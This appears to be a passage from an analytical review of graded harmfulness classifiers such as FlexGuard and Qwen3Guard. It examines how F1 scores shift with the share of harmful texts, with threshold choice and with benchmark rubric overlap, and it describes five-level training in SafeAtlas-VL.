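Ding and colleagues judge a model partly by how much its F1 changes between standards. But as the standard loosens, fewer texts count as harmful, and this alone lowers F1. For example, if a share p of texts is harmful, a program that flags every text has a recall of 1 and a precision of p. Its F1 is therefore 2p / (1 + p), which falls as p falls.

The table adds a hypothetical classifier that always catches 80 percent of harmful texts and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. The last two columns show published results on prompts.

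| Standard | Harmful share | Flag everything | Fixed error rates | FlexGuard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 66.7 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Moderate | 37.5% | 54.5 | 81.4 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| Loose | 25% | 40.0 | 76.2 | 78.3 | 67.1 |

The classifier with fixed error rates loses 8 points between the strict and loose standards, even though it classifies equally well under both. FlexGuard loses about 6, so its drop is not evidence of weakness under the loose standard. Qwen3Guard loses 16, and the falling share of harmful texts could explain roughly half of that. The other half suggests that Qwen3Guard is worse at separating severe prompts from moderate ones.

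Some of the comparison models seem to have done badly because of their thresholds, each of which Ding and colleagues picked using 400 validation texts. Llama Guard 3 scored exactly 66.67 under the strict standard on both prompts and responses, the score it would get by flagging everything. WildGuard's 54.55 on responses under the moderate standard also matches the flag-everything score, but its ordinary yes/no answers scored 77.5 on the same test. The chosen threshold therefore caused WildGuard's poor result, which is not good evidence that its harm scores can't separate mild harm from none.

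The table compares each model's average F1 using chosen thresholds with its average F1 using ordinary yes/no answers. For Qwen3Guard, the ordinary answers come from its better mode, which is strict for prompts and loose for responses.

| Model | Prompts, chosen thresholds | Prompts, ordinary answers | Responses, chosen thresholds | Responses, ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 59.1 | 53.0 | 68.9 | 66.5 |
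| WildGuard | 70.8 | 71.3 | 65.3 | 73.0 |
| BingoGuard | 74.2 | 75.7 | 76.6 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75.1 | 69.6 | 76.6 | 77.8 |
| FlexGuard | 81.8 | n/a | 80.3 | n/a |

FlexGuard still leads when compared with each rival's better result, but its lead on responses shrinks to 2.5 points. The paper's text puts FlexGuard's advantage over GPT-5 on responses at 9.64 percent, but the averages in the results table, 80.3 and 77.4, differ by only 3.7 percent.

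FlexGuard is also practical for operators with no validation texts, who can use the rubric's boundaries of 20, 40 and 60 as thresholds. These thresholds gave an average F1 of 80.3 on prompts and 78.7 on responses. A binary model's probability has no such boundaries, because 0.6 does not correspond to any particular level of harm.

The boundaries do not perfectly match FlexGuard's training scores, though. The correction that put all unsafe texts between 40 and 100 would raise the complaint about migrants from 48 to 69. This would move it from the moderate tier to the high one, and the loose standard would then block it. This may explain why choosing a threshold from data helped most on responses under the loose standard, where it raised F1 from 77.0 to 82.4.

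### Whose rubric does the test use?

FlexGuard also had an advantage on FlexBench, because Ding and colleagues used the same rubrics and instructions to produce FlexGuard's training scores and the first draft of FlexBench's labels. Annotators then checked and corrected the draft, but people who start from a suggested label may be inclined to keep it. FlexGuard was therefore trained on the benchmark's own definitions of harm, while most of the classifiers it was compared with had been trained on other definitions.

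Two models in the same experiment give some idea of how much this matters, because they learned severity levels from other rubrics. They are BingoGuard and a model that Ding and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of chatbot answers with three levels of harm. Both assign a level to each response, so an operator can choose which levels to block.

Using its levels to set the threshold raised the PKU-SafeRLHF model's average F1 on responses to 76.9, from 67.2 with its ordinary yes/no answers. BingoGuard improved from 69.1 to 74.8 under the strict standard but did slightly worse under the other two. Because FlexBench comes from a different team, this is also an independent test of BingoGuard's severity levels.

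But neither model, with averages of 76.9 and 76.6, beat the best rivals without a five-level scale, GPT-5 (77.4) and Qwen3Guard (77.8). The PKU-SafeRLHF model fell short even though its source dataset supplied 894 of the 2,000 test responses. Graded training seems to make it easier to move a threshold, but much of FlexGuard's lead over the other models may come from the shared rubric.

Public test sets with fixed binary labels don't have this problem, and FlexGuard has no clear lead on them. On prompts, its average F1 equals that of Qwen3Guard in loose mode and is just below BingoGuard's. On responses, it leads Qwen3Guard by only 0.7 points. These sets can't test whether a model still works well when the standard changes, which is the main reason to want grades. No other group appears to have published a test of FlexGuard under changing standards, and it was trained and evaluated only in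 English.

### Grades made from disagreement

In *SafeAtlas-VL*, a separate team (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared binary and five-level training on a larger scale, using a dataset of 1.5 million examples, mostly requests and responses about images. To grade the examples, they ran three guard models on them. One model has three possible outputs and the other two have two each, giving 12 combinations. The team checked how often texts with each combination were labelled unsafe in existing datasets, then grouped the combinations into five levels. For requests, the share labelled unsafe was 3, 21, 56, 85 and 97 percent, from the lowest level to the highest.

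They trained models of three sizes on binary labels and on the five levels, then tested them on 11 outside sets. Switching from binary to five-level labels produced the largest gain. A further step that used the order of the levels also helped. In this step, the model gives each text a single number, r, and learns four thresholds. The probability that the text is above threshold b is 1 / (1 + e^−(r − b)), and the risk score is the average of the four probabilities, multiplied by 100. With r = 1 and thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, the probabilities are 0.95, 0.82, 0.62 and 0.27, for a score of about 67. This resembles the simple model of labelling in which each text has one severity and each annotator has a threshold, except that here a single classifier has all the thresholds.

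These results support using more than two labels, but not necessarily severity labels. The levels record how far three guard models agree, much as Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label does. A model can learn from them which texts are close to the boundary between harmful and harmless. Binary labels discard this information, which can improve yes/no decisions. FlexGuard's invented scores varied at random, so they did not contain it.

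Doubt and severity do overlap. When people compared two examples at least two levels apart, they judged the higher-level one to be riskier 80 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for neighbouring levels. But many of these pairs would have contrasted a clearly safe example with a clearly unsafe one, a distinction that a binary label can also make. At the top of the scale, the levels can't separate degrees of harm. If all three guard models called both the comparison of migrants to vermin and the call to burn down a hostel unsafe, both would be at level five.
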